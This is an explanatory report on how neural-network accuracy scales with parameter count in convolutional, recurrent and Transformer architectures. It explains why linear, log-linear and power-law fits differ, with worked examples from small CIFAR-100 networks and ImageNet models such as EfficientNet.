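# How accuracy scales with parameter count in convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks, and why straight-line fits fail

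## What is being measured when accuracy is plotted against parameter count?

A neural network's parameter count, N, is the number of trainable weights in it, which are the values that training adjusts to make the network's outputs fit a set of examples. For about a decade, researchers have trained families of networks that differ mainly in size and plotted accuracy, or a related score, against N. Bigger networks usually do better, but each added parameter helps less than the one before, and the curve is often regular enough for a short formula to describe. Researchers call these formulas scaling laws and use them to estimate a network's performance before training it.

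Plots of accuracy against parameter count need careful reading because different architectures use parameters differently, and accuracy is only one of several scores, which do not always improve together. This report covers convolutional networks, used mostly for images; recurrent networks, used for sequences such as speech and text; and Transformers, the basis of today's large language models.

### Where the parameters sit

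A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids, or channels (a colour photograph has three), and produces a new stack. Each output channel has its own kernel, a small block of weights covering k × k pixels in every input channel. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies each weight by the corresponding input number, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It uses the same weights and bias at every position, so a layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels has c_out(k²c_in + 1) parameters. *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (Ren, Yoo and Hoisie, 2019) gives this formula. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka (2024) uses the example of a layer with three input channels, five output channels and 5 × 5 kernels, which has 76 parameters per kernel, including the bias, and 380 in total. A larger image requires more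 arithmetic but does not change the parameter count.

A recurrent layer reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward. The commonest kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), keeps a memory c and an output h. At each step it computes three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. As the textbook chapter *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* explains them, the input gate i controls whether new input affects the memory, the forget gate f whether the old memory survives, and the output gate o whether the memory affects the output. In the notation of *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), the update is

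c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · tanh(U h_(t−1) + W x_t + b), and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t),

where x_t is the current input. The three gates and the new material inside the tanh each need two matrices and a bias of their own, so there are four sets of weights. For an input of m numbers and a memory of n, *SLIM LSTMs* (2018) gives the total as 4(n² + nm + n), which becomes 4u(2u + 1) when both widths equal u. A layer of 100 units has 4 × 100 × 201 = 80,400 parameters, however long the sequence. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, use this total for their speech models; it leaves out 2u weights, here 200, that belong to a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

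A Transformer layer handles all positions of a sequence at once. In the design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of each query with every key, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and averages the values using those weights. A fourth matrix mixes the result. Then a small feed-forward network, the same at every position, widens the vector fourfold and narrows it again. At width u, the four attention matrices hold 4u² parameters and the two feed-forward matrices hold 8u². The total is 12u², or 3,145,728 at the paper's width of 512. Droppo and Elibol's exact count, u(12u + 13), includes biases and normalisation and is only 0.2 percent larger at that width. As in the other two architectures, doubling the width roughly quadruples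 N.

Language models also have embedding weights, a table that assigns a vector to each word piece (token) in the vocabulary and often another for positions. Including them in N can change a plot considerably. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and contexts of 1,024. One of their small networks, with two layers of width 128, has about 393,000 parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. A network with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 1.47 billion without embeddings and 1.56 billion with them. Including embeddings therefore multiplies N by nearly 18 for the small network but raises it by only 6 percent for the large one, which changes the slope of any line between them. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out because networks of different depths then fell on a single trend. Chinchilla, the other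 well-known study of language-model scaling, counted all parameters, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

Networks with nearly the same parameter count N can also distribute their parameters very differently. Ren and colleagues list two image classifiers of almost equal size, AlexNet with 61.1 million parameters and ResNet-152 with 60.2 million. Only about 2 million of AlexNet's parameters are in convolutional layers. The rest are in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight between every input and every output. ResNet-152 is almost entirely convolutional.

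Each point on the plot also depends on training-set size and training compute. Training-set size, D, is the number of training examples, or of tokens for a language model. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. For Transformers, C ≈ 6ND, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass, which is used to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. A network of 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Kaplan and colleagues found a clean relation between loss and N only when neither D nor C was the bottleneck. When the training set is small, a curve of accuracy against N partly reflects the limited data.

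### Accuracy, error rate and loss

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the network gives its highest score to the correct answer. The error rate is 1 minus accuracy. Both change in jumps, when one answer's score passes another's, so training instead minimises a smooth quantity called the loss. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, about 6.9, and an error rate of 99.9 percent.

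The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression Implementation* has an example with two items and three classes. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on the first item and 0.5 on the second, so the losses are 2.30 and 0.69, which average 1.50. Only the second answer is right, so accuracy is 50 percent. More training might raise the two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.8 while a wrong class still leads on the first item with 0.5. The average loss would then fall by more than half, to 0.71, but accuracy would stay at 50 percent.

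*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains the gap by noting that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the correct class gets a probability of 1, whereas classification error reaches its minimum once the correct class ranks first. The two can even diverge during training. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of small photographs, its average test loss began to rise late in the run. The rise came entirely from images the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

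### Power laws and the axes that straighten them

A power law is a relation of the form y = A N^(−α), where α is the scaling exponent. Doubling N multiplies y by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of N. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α. For example, if a hypothetical family of networks has an error rate of 40 percent at a million parameters, and every tenfold increase in N halves that rate, then α ≈ 0.301.

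| N | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy over previous row | log₁₀ of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 60% | | −0.398 |
| 10 million | 20% | 80% | 20 points | −0.699 |
| 100 million | 10% | 90% | 10 points | −1.000 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 95% | 5 points | −1.301 |

On ordinary axes, accuracy rises steeply and then appears to level off. The first 9 million extra parameters add 20 points, and the last 900 million add 5. On half-logarithmic axes, where only N is logarithmic, the four points are evenly spaced horizontally, but the curve still bends because each gain in accuracy is half the previous one. The points fall on a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic and the vertical axis shows error instead of accuracy. The base-10 logarithm of error then drops by 0.301 at each step.

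Real curves cannot all keep falling for ever, so many fits add a constant: y = E + A N^(−α). E is the floor, the value the fitted curve approaches as N grows without limit. When y is a loss, y − E is the reducible loss. With a floor of 5 percent, the invented networks would have error rates of 45, 25, 15 and 10 percent. Only the part above the floor still halves each time, so the total error no longer forms a straight line on logarithmic axes.

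A fitted floor may include more than irreducible loss, the part that comes from randomness in the data and that no model can remove. For example, even a perfect predictor must sometimes miss the next word when a sentence can reasonably go on in several ways. The fitted floor may also include the penalty for a training set that stayed the same size while N grew, and with few points it may be a poor estimate.

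### The measurements against training-set size

Theorists were deriving power laws for learning in the early 1990s, mostly for error against D and with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern empirical work from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They took leading networks in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they cut the training data into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, over two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the network that did best on one fixed validation set. The best errors followed power laws in D, with much smaller exponents than theory had suggested.

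| Task and network | Score | Exponent of score against D | Exponent of best N against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, LSTM | error per token | 0.128 | – |
| Next word, two-layer LSTM | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Next character, another recurrent design | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 0.78 |
| Images, ResNet | error rate | 0.309 | 0.573 |
| Speech, Deep Speech 2 | error per character | 0.299 | – |

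Hestness and colleagues write the score exponents with a minus sign. Neither column gives error against parameter count, though both are easy to quote as if they did. The exponent of 0.309 for images means that doubling the number of training images, and choosing the best network afresh, cuts the error rate by about 19 percent. The exponent of 0.573 means that the best network then has about 49 percent more parameters. Dividing 0.309 by 0.573 gives 0.54, which looks like an exponent for N but describes networks and training sets that grow together. With D fixed, adding parameters could reduce error far less.

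The exponent also depends on which score is used. For the same image networks it was 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.488 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. The exponent also depends on whether the network's size is fixed as data is added. When the group held a translation network at 17 million parameters, its error levelled off as the network ran out of capacity, and a power law with a floor fitted the curve with an exponent of 0.36. When the group let the network grow with the data, the straight stretch was longer and the exponent was the 0.128 in the table. A larger network got below the floor of the 17-million-parameter network, so that floor was not irreducible.

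Soon afterwards, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treated error as a joint function of parameter count N and dataset size D. In Villalobos's notation, the function is L = A N^(−a) + B D^(−b) + E. The next year, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the cross-entropy loss of Transformer language models with ample data falls as N^(−0.076), where N excludes embedding parameters. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by 5 percent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

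### Three things called a linear fit

A 2017 image-classification study by Sun and colleagues, which Hestness and colleagues mention, concluded that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. This relationship and a power law both plot as straight lines, but on different axes, so the phrase "linear fit" is ambiguous unless the axes are specified. In work on model size, it can mean a line through accuracy against N, accuracy against log N (a log-linear fit), or log error against log N (a power law).

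The usual way to fit any of these lines is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. R² compares that sum with the sum from ignoring N and predicting the average every time. An R² of 1 means the line passes through every point, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than the average.

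The four invented networks give very different results under the three readings. Accuracy against N has an R² of 0.42, with a slope of 0.02 points per million parameters. Accuracy against log N has an R² of 0.92, with 11.5 points for each tenfold increase. Log error against log N has an R² of exactly 1, because the numbers came from a power law in the first place. (Strictly, the last figure is not comparable with the other two, since it measures misses in the logarithm of the error and not in points of accuracy.)

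The four accuracies form an arch around the log-linear line, even though its R² of 0.92 would pass for a good fit in many papers. The smallest network lies 4 points below the line, the next two lie 4.5 and 3 points above it, and the largest lies 3.5 points below it. Random scatter would not usually produce this pattern. R² depends on the sizes of the misses but not their order, so it cannot be used to distinguish a curve from a noisy straight line.

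## What goes wrong when a straight line is fitted to accuracy against size?

The four invented networks followed a power law by construction, but measured accuracies may not. Eight small convolutional networks are enough to show how well each of the three straight lines fits real data. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square and belonging to one of 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks came from two families. ScaleCNN is a plain convolutional design, which they trained in eight sizes, and MobileNetV2 is designed to use less arithmetic, which they trained in ten. The researchers trained each size five times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights, and averaged the results.

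ScaleCNN has four blocks of two convolutional layers each, followed by a fully connected layer that scores the classes. The blocks have c, 2c, 4c and 8c channels. Only c varies, from 4 to 64, while depth and training settings stay the same. The published counts fit N = 1,143c² + 887c + 100 exactly. The squared term is the convolutional kernels, and most of the rest is the final layer. Widening the network sixteenfold therefore multiplies N by 216. (Image classifiers have no embedding weights, so N is the full total.)

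| N | Accuracy | Points gained per extra million parameters | Points gained per tenfold increase in N | Local exponent of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,936 | 41.71% | | | |
| 80,348 | 56.73% | 257 | 26.6 | 0.230 |
| 175,336 | 62.91% | 65 | 18.2 | 0.197 |
| 306,900 | 66.49% | 27 | 14.7 | 0.181 |
| 679,756 | 70.05% | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.141 |
| 1,198,916 | 71.81% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 0.107 |
| 2,676,148 | 73.82% | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.092 |
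| 4,738,596 | 75.32% | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.103 |

The accuracies are from the paper, and the last three columns are calculated from them. Each of these columns compares a network with the next smaller one. The local exponent is the exponent of a power law fitted to those two networks alone. If one of the straight lines were correct, the values in its column would all be equal, but the values fall in all three columns. Chance explains little of this decline, since the five runs at each size typically differ from their average by less than half a point.

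### Accuracy against N

For a line through accuracy against N, least squares needs only a few sums. The average network has 1.235 million parameters and an accuracy of 64.86 percent. Multiply each network's distance from the average N by its distance from the average accuracy, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances in N. With N in millions, that is 84.45 / 19.45, or 4.34 points per million parameters. The line is

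accuracy = 59.5 + 4.34 × (N in millions),

with an R² of 0.42. At the smallest network it gives 59.6 percent, almost 18 points too high. It is also too high for the next smallest, then too low for five networks in a row, then nearly 5 points too high for the largest.

The fitted line passes 100 percent at 9.3 million parameters and reaches 103 percent at 10 million, about twice the size of the largest network tested. A better estimate of the slope would not fix this, because any rising straight line eventually exceeds 100 percent, the maximum possible accuracy.

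Returns shrink long before that limit. The first 58,000 extra parameters raise accuracy by 15 points, and the last two million raise it by 1.5. The gain per parameter falls by a factor of about 350 across the table, so a single slope of 4.34 fits hardly any of the table. In *ThriftyNets*, Coiffier, Boukli Hacene and Gripon (2020) saw the same pattern in a very different design, which applies one convolutional layer repeatedly. They varied the number of filters in that layer and found that an extra 1 percent of accuracy can require many more parameters once accuracy is high.

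There is a further difficulty in the way the sizes are spaced. Researchers who want to cover several orders of magnitude usually choose sizes by ratio, so on an ordinary axis the small networks crowd together at the left and the largest stands far off to the right. Six of the eight ScaleCNN models lie in the leftmost quarter of the range. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 20* (2015) explains why this matters for least squares. A line can only shift and tilt, and a point near the average x has almost no say in the tilt, whereas a point far from the average has a great deal. The usual measure of this is leverage:

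h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where n is the number of points, x̄ is the average x, and the sum runs over all the points. Leverage depends only on where a point sits along the horizontal axis, not on its accuracy. The largest ScaleCNN model has a leverage of 0.125 + 0.631 = 0.756. If its measured accuracy rose by one point, the line at that size would rise by about three quarters of a point. The next largest has a leverage of 0.23 and the smallest 0.20.

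Penn State's *Influential Points* gives a common rule that flags any point whose leverage is more than three times the average. For a straight line fitted to eight points, the threshold is 0.75, and the largest network is just above it. High leverage does no harm when a point continues the trend of the others, but the largest network falls below that trend. Removing it raises the slope from 4.34 to 7.85 percentage points per million parameters, and the new line predicts an accuracy of 94.8 percent for that network, compared with its actual 75.3 percent.

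Removing the smallest network also cuts the slope, to 2.95, because that network lies so far below the line, even though it has little leverage. The slope ranges from about 3 to 8 depending on which of the eight networks is left out, so it mostly reflects which sizes the experimenters happened to train.

### Accuracy against the logarithm of N

Taking the logarithm of N spreads the networks out much more evenly. The largest network's leverage falls to 0.38, and the smallest now has the most, at 0.51. The fit also improves a great deal:

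accuracy = −11.2 + 13.5 × log₁₀ N,

with an R² of 0.91. Each tenfold increase in N is now worth 13.5 points wherever it happens. The measured gain, though, starts at about 27 points per tenfold increase and ends at about 6. The line overstates the smallest network by 5.8 points and the largest by 3.8, and understates the five from 80,348 to 1.2 million parameters. This is the same arch that the invented networks formed, and much the same R².

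Logarithmic spacing also doesn't solve the problem of the upper limit. The log-linear fit still reaches 100 percent, at about 167 million parameters instead of 9 million. That is too far beyond the data to affect anyone working with networks of this size, but the fit goes wrong well before then. Around the largest networks tested, its slope is already more than twice the measured one, so its forecasts are too optimistic even just beyond the data.

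### The logarithm of error against the logarithm of N

Alnemari and colleagues themselves fitted a power law to the error rate. They found an exponent of 0.156 and an R² of 0.965, and the averages in their table give the same values. With the error rate in percent, the fit is

error = 255 × N^(−0.156).

Doubling N cuts the error rate by about 10 percent, and halving the error takes about 85 times as many parameters. The error given by this formula stays above zero however large N becomes, so accuracy stays below 100 percent. Below about 430 parameters, the formula gives an error rate above the 99 percent expected from random guessing. That hardly matters here, because even a ScaleCNN with c = 1 would have 2,130 parameters.

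The power law also gives diminishing returns on the logarithmic axis, which the log-linear fit cannot do. The gain in accuracy per small proportional increase in N is α times the current error rate, so it shrinks as the error shrinks. The fitted curve gains 17 points per tenfold increase in N between the two smallest networks and 9 between the two largest. The measured gains fall more steeply, from 27 to 6.

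Working in logarithms also changes what counts as a large miss. A miss of 1 percent of the error counts the same whether the error is large or small, which is why *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) minimises squared misses in the logarithm. Comparing the three fits directly requires converting the power law's values back into points of accuracy. The table gives measured accuracy minus fitted accuracy.

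| N | Line in N | Line in log N | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,936 | −17.9 | −5.8 | −4.7 |
| 80,348 | −3.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| 175,336 | +2.7 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
| 306,900 | +5.7 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 679,756 | +7.6 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| 1,198,916 | +7.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 2,676,148 | +2.7 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 4,738,596 | −4.7 | −3.8 | −1.5 |
| Root mean square | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The power law is the best of the three, but its misses follow the same sign pattern as the log-linear fit's: one negative, then five positive, then two negative. The local exponents are consistent with this pattern. They fall from 0.23 between the two smallest networks to about 0.10 at the top, passing through 0.156 at around 300,000 parameters. Alnemari and colleagues describe the decline as smooth and monotonic, but their accuracies give 0.092 for the second-to-last step and 0.103 for the last. A difference that small could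 easily come from variation between seeds.

They consider the falling exponent consistent with a broken power law, whose steepness changes gradually from one stretch to the next. Adding a constant floor to the single power law would also remove most of the bend.

Predicting the largest network's accuracy from the other seven is a harder test than fitting all eight. The line in N predicts 94.8 percent, the log-linear fit 81.4 percent and the power law 77.7 percent, against a measured 75.3 percent. All three are too high because accuracy gains shrink faster with size than they do in any of the formulas. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that scaling fits should always be tested this way, because the curve parameters that best match the observed points are often not the ones that predict best beyond them.

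### Why an R² of 0.965 did not reveal the bend

Over a 216-fold range of N, the ScaleCNN error rate falls from 58 to 25 percent, so the flat line that serves as the yardstick for R² does very badly, and almost any line with a sensible downward slope looks good beside it. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon (2015) write the value that R² approaches with plenty of data as

R² = β² Var(x) / (β² Var(x) + σ²),

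where β is the slope, Var(x) is the spread of the x values and σ² is the scatter around the line. A wider range of x pushes R² up even when nothing else changes. The notes include a simulated curve that falls and then rises again, which no straight line can follow, and a line through it still has an R² of 0.745. As with the invented networks, the power law's 0.965 and the log-linear fit's 0.91 are not on one scale, so the root mean square misses above are the fairer comparison.

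Power laws are also fitted to frequency distributions. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) finds that a low r² can rule out a power law there, but a high r² is weak evidence for one, because quite different curves can look almost straight on logarithmic axes.

A straight line can have a near-perfect R² and still be the wrong shape. NIST's *Case Study --- Pontius Data* fits one to 40 readings of how far a load cell, an instrument for measuring force, deflects under 20 different loads. The software prints R² as 100.0 percent, and the fit looks fine on an ordinary plot, but the gaps between the readings and the line form a clear curve. Each load was measured twice, so these gaps can be compared with the disagreement between repeat readings. If the line were right, the ratio of the two, each suitably averaged, would be around 1, but it is 215. Adding a term in the square of the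 load reduces the average gap from 0.00183 to 0.00016.

The same test can be used for ScaleCNN because it has five seeds at each size. Its published averages and spreads give a ratio of roughly 200 for the power law. An average over five seeds is uncertain by at most about 0.2 points, but the power law misses the accuracy of the smallest network by 4.7 points and that of the largest by 1.5.

Alnemari and colleagues report an exponent of 0.156 ± 0.002, where 0.002 is the variation between seeds. The variation is small because every seed produces nearly the same bent curve, and therefore nearly the same best-fit line. This shows that the experiment is repeatable, but not that 0.156 describes any particular stretch of the data well.

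The simplest safeguard is to plot the residuals (measured minus fitted values) against size. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part* recommends this as the main check, because any systematic pattern left in the residuals means the formula could be better. Alnemari and colleagues made such a plot, having decided in advance to count the power law as unsupported if R² fell below 0.9 or if the residuals showed systematic non-monotonic structure. R² met the threshold, but the residuals change direction partway along, and the paper's caption describes them as showing systematic curvature. The single exponent therefore failed their rule, yet they conclude that scaling laws extend to networks this small. Their description of the fits as an "approximate power law" is a fair summary of the broad trend.

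### MobileNetV2 and the limits of the evidence

MobileNetV2, the second family, departs from a straight line more abruptly. Across ten widths, from 214,180 to 19.8 million parameters, its error rate has a fitted exponent of 0.106 and an R² of 0.914, but the local exponents of the first three steps are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.23. Alnemari and colleagues suspected chance and reran the smallest networks, but the pattern held across all five seeds. They suggest that rounding channel counts to whole numbers may change the capacity of narrow networks in jumps, but have not tested this.

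Accuracy almost stops rising at the top of the size range. Going from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters raises it from 70.01 to 70.15 percent, a local exponent of 0.006. This 0.14-point gain is no larger than the uncertainty from the seeds, so the true gain may be zero. The fitted power law predicts about 72.5 percent for the largest network. Someone with only the first nine sizes and an R² above 0.9 would have had little warning that accuracy would level off.

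The two families also show that a line fitted to one design carries over poorly to another. ScaleCNN reaches 75.3 percent with 4.7 million parameters, 5 points more than MobileNetV2 reaches with four times as many. Other networks that Coiffier and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 differ as widely. With 600,000 parameters, a Wide-ResNet scores 69.1 percent and their own ThriftyNet scores 74.4 percent, while a DenseNet with 800,000 scores 77.7 percent. Training methods differ among these networks, so not all of the gap is due to architecture. Still, their scores differ by almost 9 points at nearly the same size, which is as much as ScaleCNN gains when N grows fifteenfold.

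Alnemari and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data, which all come from one set of small images. The training set has 50,000 images at every model size, so the largest MobileNetV2 has 396 parameters per image, and they describe the upper end of their range as partly a study of overfitting. The largest ScaleCNN models have a training loss of about 0.028, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of around 97 percent on a typical training image, yet the biggest gets a quarter of the test images wrong. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the shortage of images rather than a limit on what more parameters can do.

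Only width varies, so parameters, arithmetic and memory all rise together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Most runs also failed the experiment's check that training had finished. However, doubling the training time for three of the ScaleCNN sizes changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain a bend of several points.

Both exponents are larger than the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models, but the comparison is not valid because theirs was fitted to cross-entropy loss rather than error rate. When Alnemari and colleagues fitted training loss for the same runs of their own networks, the exponents were several times larger, at 0.84 for ScaleCNN and 0.30 for MobileNetV2.

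Eight sizes in one family and ten in the other are enough to reject a straight line in N, and the repeated seeds are enough to show that a single power law deviates from the ScaleCNN data. But there are too few sizes to choose between alternatives such as a broken power law and a power law above a floor. That would require more closely spaced widths and a comparison method that penalises each formula for its extra adjustable constants.

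## How does accuracy grow with size in convolutional networks?

Most of the published evidence on larger convolutional networks comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Some studies compare networks of different designs and find hardly any link between parameter count and accuracy. Others enlarge one design step by step and find steady but shrinking gains. These findings are compatible because mixing designs can hide or even reverse the effect of size. ScaleCNN is a single design in which only the width changes.

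### Networks of different designs

Iandola (2016), in *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale*, plotted the size of several well-known networks against their top-5 ImageNet accuracy. GoogLeNet matched VGG-19 with about a tenth of the parameters (roughly 14 million versus 144 million), and Network-in-Network matched AlexNet with about an eighth (roughly 7.5 million versus 62 million). These parameter counts are calculated from the file sizes in the thesis, at four bytes per weight.

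Iandola gives two reasons why GoogLeNet and Network-in-Network have fewer parameters than AlexNet and VGG. First, they use many 1 × 1 kernels, while AlexNet and VGG use 3 × 3 or larger ones. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has 65,792 parameters with 1 × 1 kernels and 590,080 with 3 × 3 kernels. Second, the fully connected layers take up more than 150 megabytes in both AlexNet and VGG, while GoogLeNet has smaller ones and Network-in-Network has none.

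Removing fully connected layers may save little arithmetic. Network-in-Network needs 6.7 trillion operations to process a training batch of 1,024 images, compared with 7.0 trillion for AlexNet. Fully connected layers use each weight only once per image, so removing them reduces the parameter count N far more than the computation.

Bianco, Cadene and colleagues (2018) compared more than 40 networks on ImageNet in *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures*. They found no linear relationship between parameter count and accuracy. VGG-13, for example, is far larger than ResNet-18 but about equally accurate. They also divided each network's accuracy by its parameter count to measure how efficiently it used its parameters, and small networks built for phones scored highest. That ratio favours small networks almost automatically, because accuracy varies much less than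 size. In any family with diminishing returns, the smallest network will usually have the best ratio.

Bianco and colleagues collected these networks, already trained, from several sources. The input images ranged from 224 to 331 pixels on a side, and the networks date from different years, during which training methods improved. A regression of accuracy on N across these networks therefore combines the effect of size with the effects of design, year, image resolution and training recipe. If newer designs are smaller and more accurate, the fitted slope can even be negative.

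Five networks listed in *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) are enough to produce this reversal. Two are ResNets, a 2015 design, and three are EfficientNets, which Tan and Le introduced.

| Network | N | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 million | 79.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2 million | 80.1% |

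Within each family, the larger network is always more accurate. In a log-linear fit, accuracy rises by 5.0 points per tenfold increase in N for the ResNets and 12.4 for the EfficientNets. A single line through all five networks falls by 1.3 points per tenfold increase, because the difference between the families outweighs the gains within them. On average, the ResNets are over five times as large as these EfficientNets and 1.9 points less accurate.

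Fitting one shared slope, with a separate starting level for each family, gives a gain of 7.3 points per tenfold increase in parameter count. The pooled slope also depends on which networks are included. Adding the five larger EfficientNets makes it positive, at 3.2 points, but still lower than the slope within either family. Separate starting levels remove the effect of differences in design and training only if design and training stay the same within each family, and they require at least two sizes per family. Many networks in a typical benchmark table fail one or both conditions.

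### Depth, width and image resolution

A designer can enlarge a convolutional network by adding layers (depth), adding channels to each layer (width) or feeding it larger images (resolution). A convolutional layer with k × k filters has k² × c_in × c_out weights (ignoring biases) and applies them at each of the H × W positions in its output grid, so it performs k² × c_in × c_out × H × W multiplications. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles both parameters and arithmetic, and doubling the width quadruples both. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the arithmetic but leaves the number of parameters unchanged.

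In Iandola's analysis of Network-in-Network, quadrupling the number of input pixels multiplied computation by 4.3 without changing the number of parameters. Removing one of the layers that shrink the grid partway through the network multiplied computation by 3.8, also without adding parameters, because every later layer then had more positions to cover. Network-in-Network can accept a larger image because its last step averages each channel's whole grid into one number. A fully connected layer would need more weights for a larger grid, since it has a separate weight for every position.

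Larger images can improve accuracy because they contain finer detail. Tan and Le compared the effects of increasing depth, width or resolution alone in existing networks, using roughly four times the original computation each time. Their compound method, described below, increases all three together.

| Change | Effect on convolutional parameters | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
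| None | – | 76.0% | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| 4 × depth | about × 4 | 78.1% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| 2 × width | about × 4 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| 2 × resolution | none | 77.5% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| All three together | about × 2 for B0 | 78.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

In Tan and Le's tests of EfficientNet-B0, doubling the resolution raised accuracy as much as quadrupling the parameters by adding depth or width. Increasing depth, width and resolution together raised it about twice as much as any single change, with about half the parameters of the deeper or wider version. The parameter comparisons follow from the formula above. Because resolution doesn't change N, the gain from doubling it would be a vertical jump on a plot of accuracy against N.

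Tan and Le found that each method used alone soon brings diminishing returns, with accuracy levelling off at around 80 percent. They suggest that the three depend on each other. A larger image needs more layers so that each output can take in a large enough part of it, and more channels to represent the extra detail. Their compound scaling therefore ties all three to one number, φ:

depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, resolution × 1.15^φ.

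The three constants came from a small search on EfficientNet-B0, constrained so that (depth factor) × (width factor)² × (resolution factor)² is about 2 when φ = 1. The chosen values give 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92, so each increase of 1 in φ nearly doubles the arithmetic. Parameters grow more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1² = 1.45, because higher resolution adds none. Seven such steps would give about 96 times the arithmetic and 14 times the parameters. The published increases from B0 to B7 are close, at 95 and 12.5 times.

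| Network | N | Operations per image | Accuracy | Local exponent of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 million | 0.39 billion | 77.11% | |
| B1 | 7.8 million | 0.70 billion | 79.13% | 0.24 |
| B2 | 9.2 million | 1.0 billion | 80.07% | 0.28 |
| B3 | 12 million | 1.8 billion | 81.59% | 0.30 |
| B4 | 19 million | 4.2 billion | 82.89% | 0.16 |
| B5 | 30 million | 9.9 billion | 83.60% | 0.09 |
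| B6 | 43 million | 19 billion | 83.95% | 0.06 |
| B7 | 66 million | 37 billion | 84.26% | 0.05 |

The local exponents are calculated from Tan and Le's figures. The rounded parameter counts make the first few values uncertain, but the fall from about 0.3 to 0.05 is far too large for rounding to explain. As with ScaleCNN, no single power law in N fits the whole range. Even the higher exponents overstate the effect of parameters alone, because the images also grew, from 224 pixels on a side for B0 to 600 for B7.

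B7 matched the accuracy of GPipe, a convolutional network with 557 million parameters, using 8.4 times fewer. Tan and Le attribute their networks' advantage over earlier ones to a combination of better basic design, scaling and training settings, so the factor of 8.4 does not measure the benefit of compound scaling alone.

### Better training at the same size

Training methods have also improved enough to make old accuracy figures misleading. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) retrained ResNet-50 with methods that had become standard for Vision Transformers, which are Transformers applied to images. They trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and distorted or blended the training images more heavily. Accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with no change to the network's design. This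 2.7-point gain is larger than the 1.8-point gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in Tan and Le's list, even though ResNet-152 has 2.3 times as many parameters.

Liu and colleagues then redesigned the network in stages, keeping computation roughly constant and borrowing many choices from Vision Transformers. One of the larger gains, one point, came from depthwise convolution, in which each kernel processes only one channel. This saves enough computation to widen the network. Another 0.7 points came from removing most of the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. The finished network, ConvNeXt-T, reached 82.0 percent with 29 million parameters, against ResNet-50's 26 million. Of the total gain of 5.9 points, 2.7 came from training and 3.2 from design, at almost the same N.

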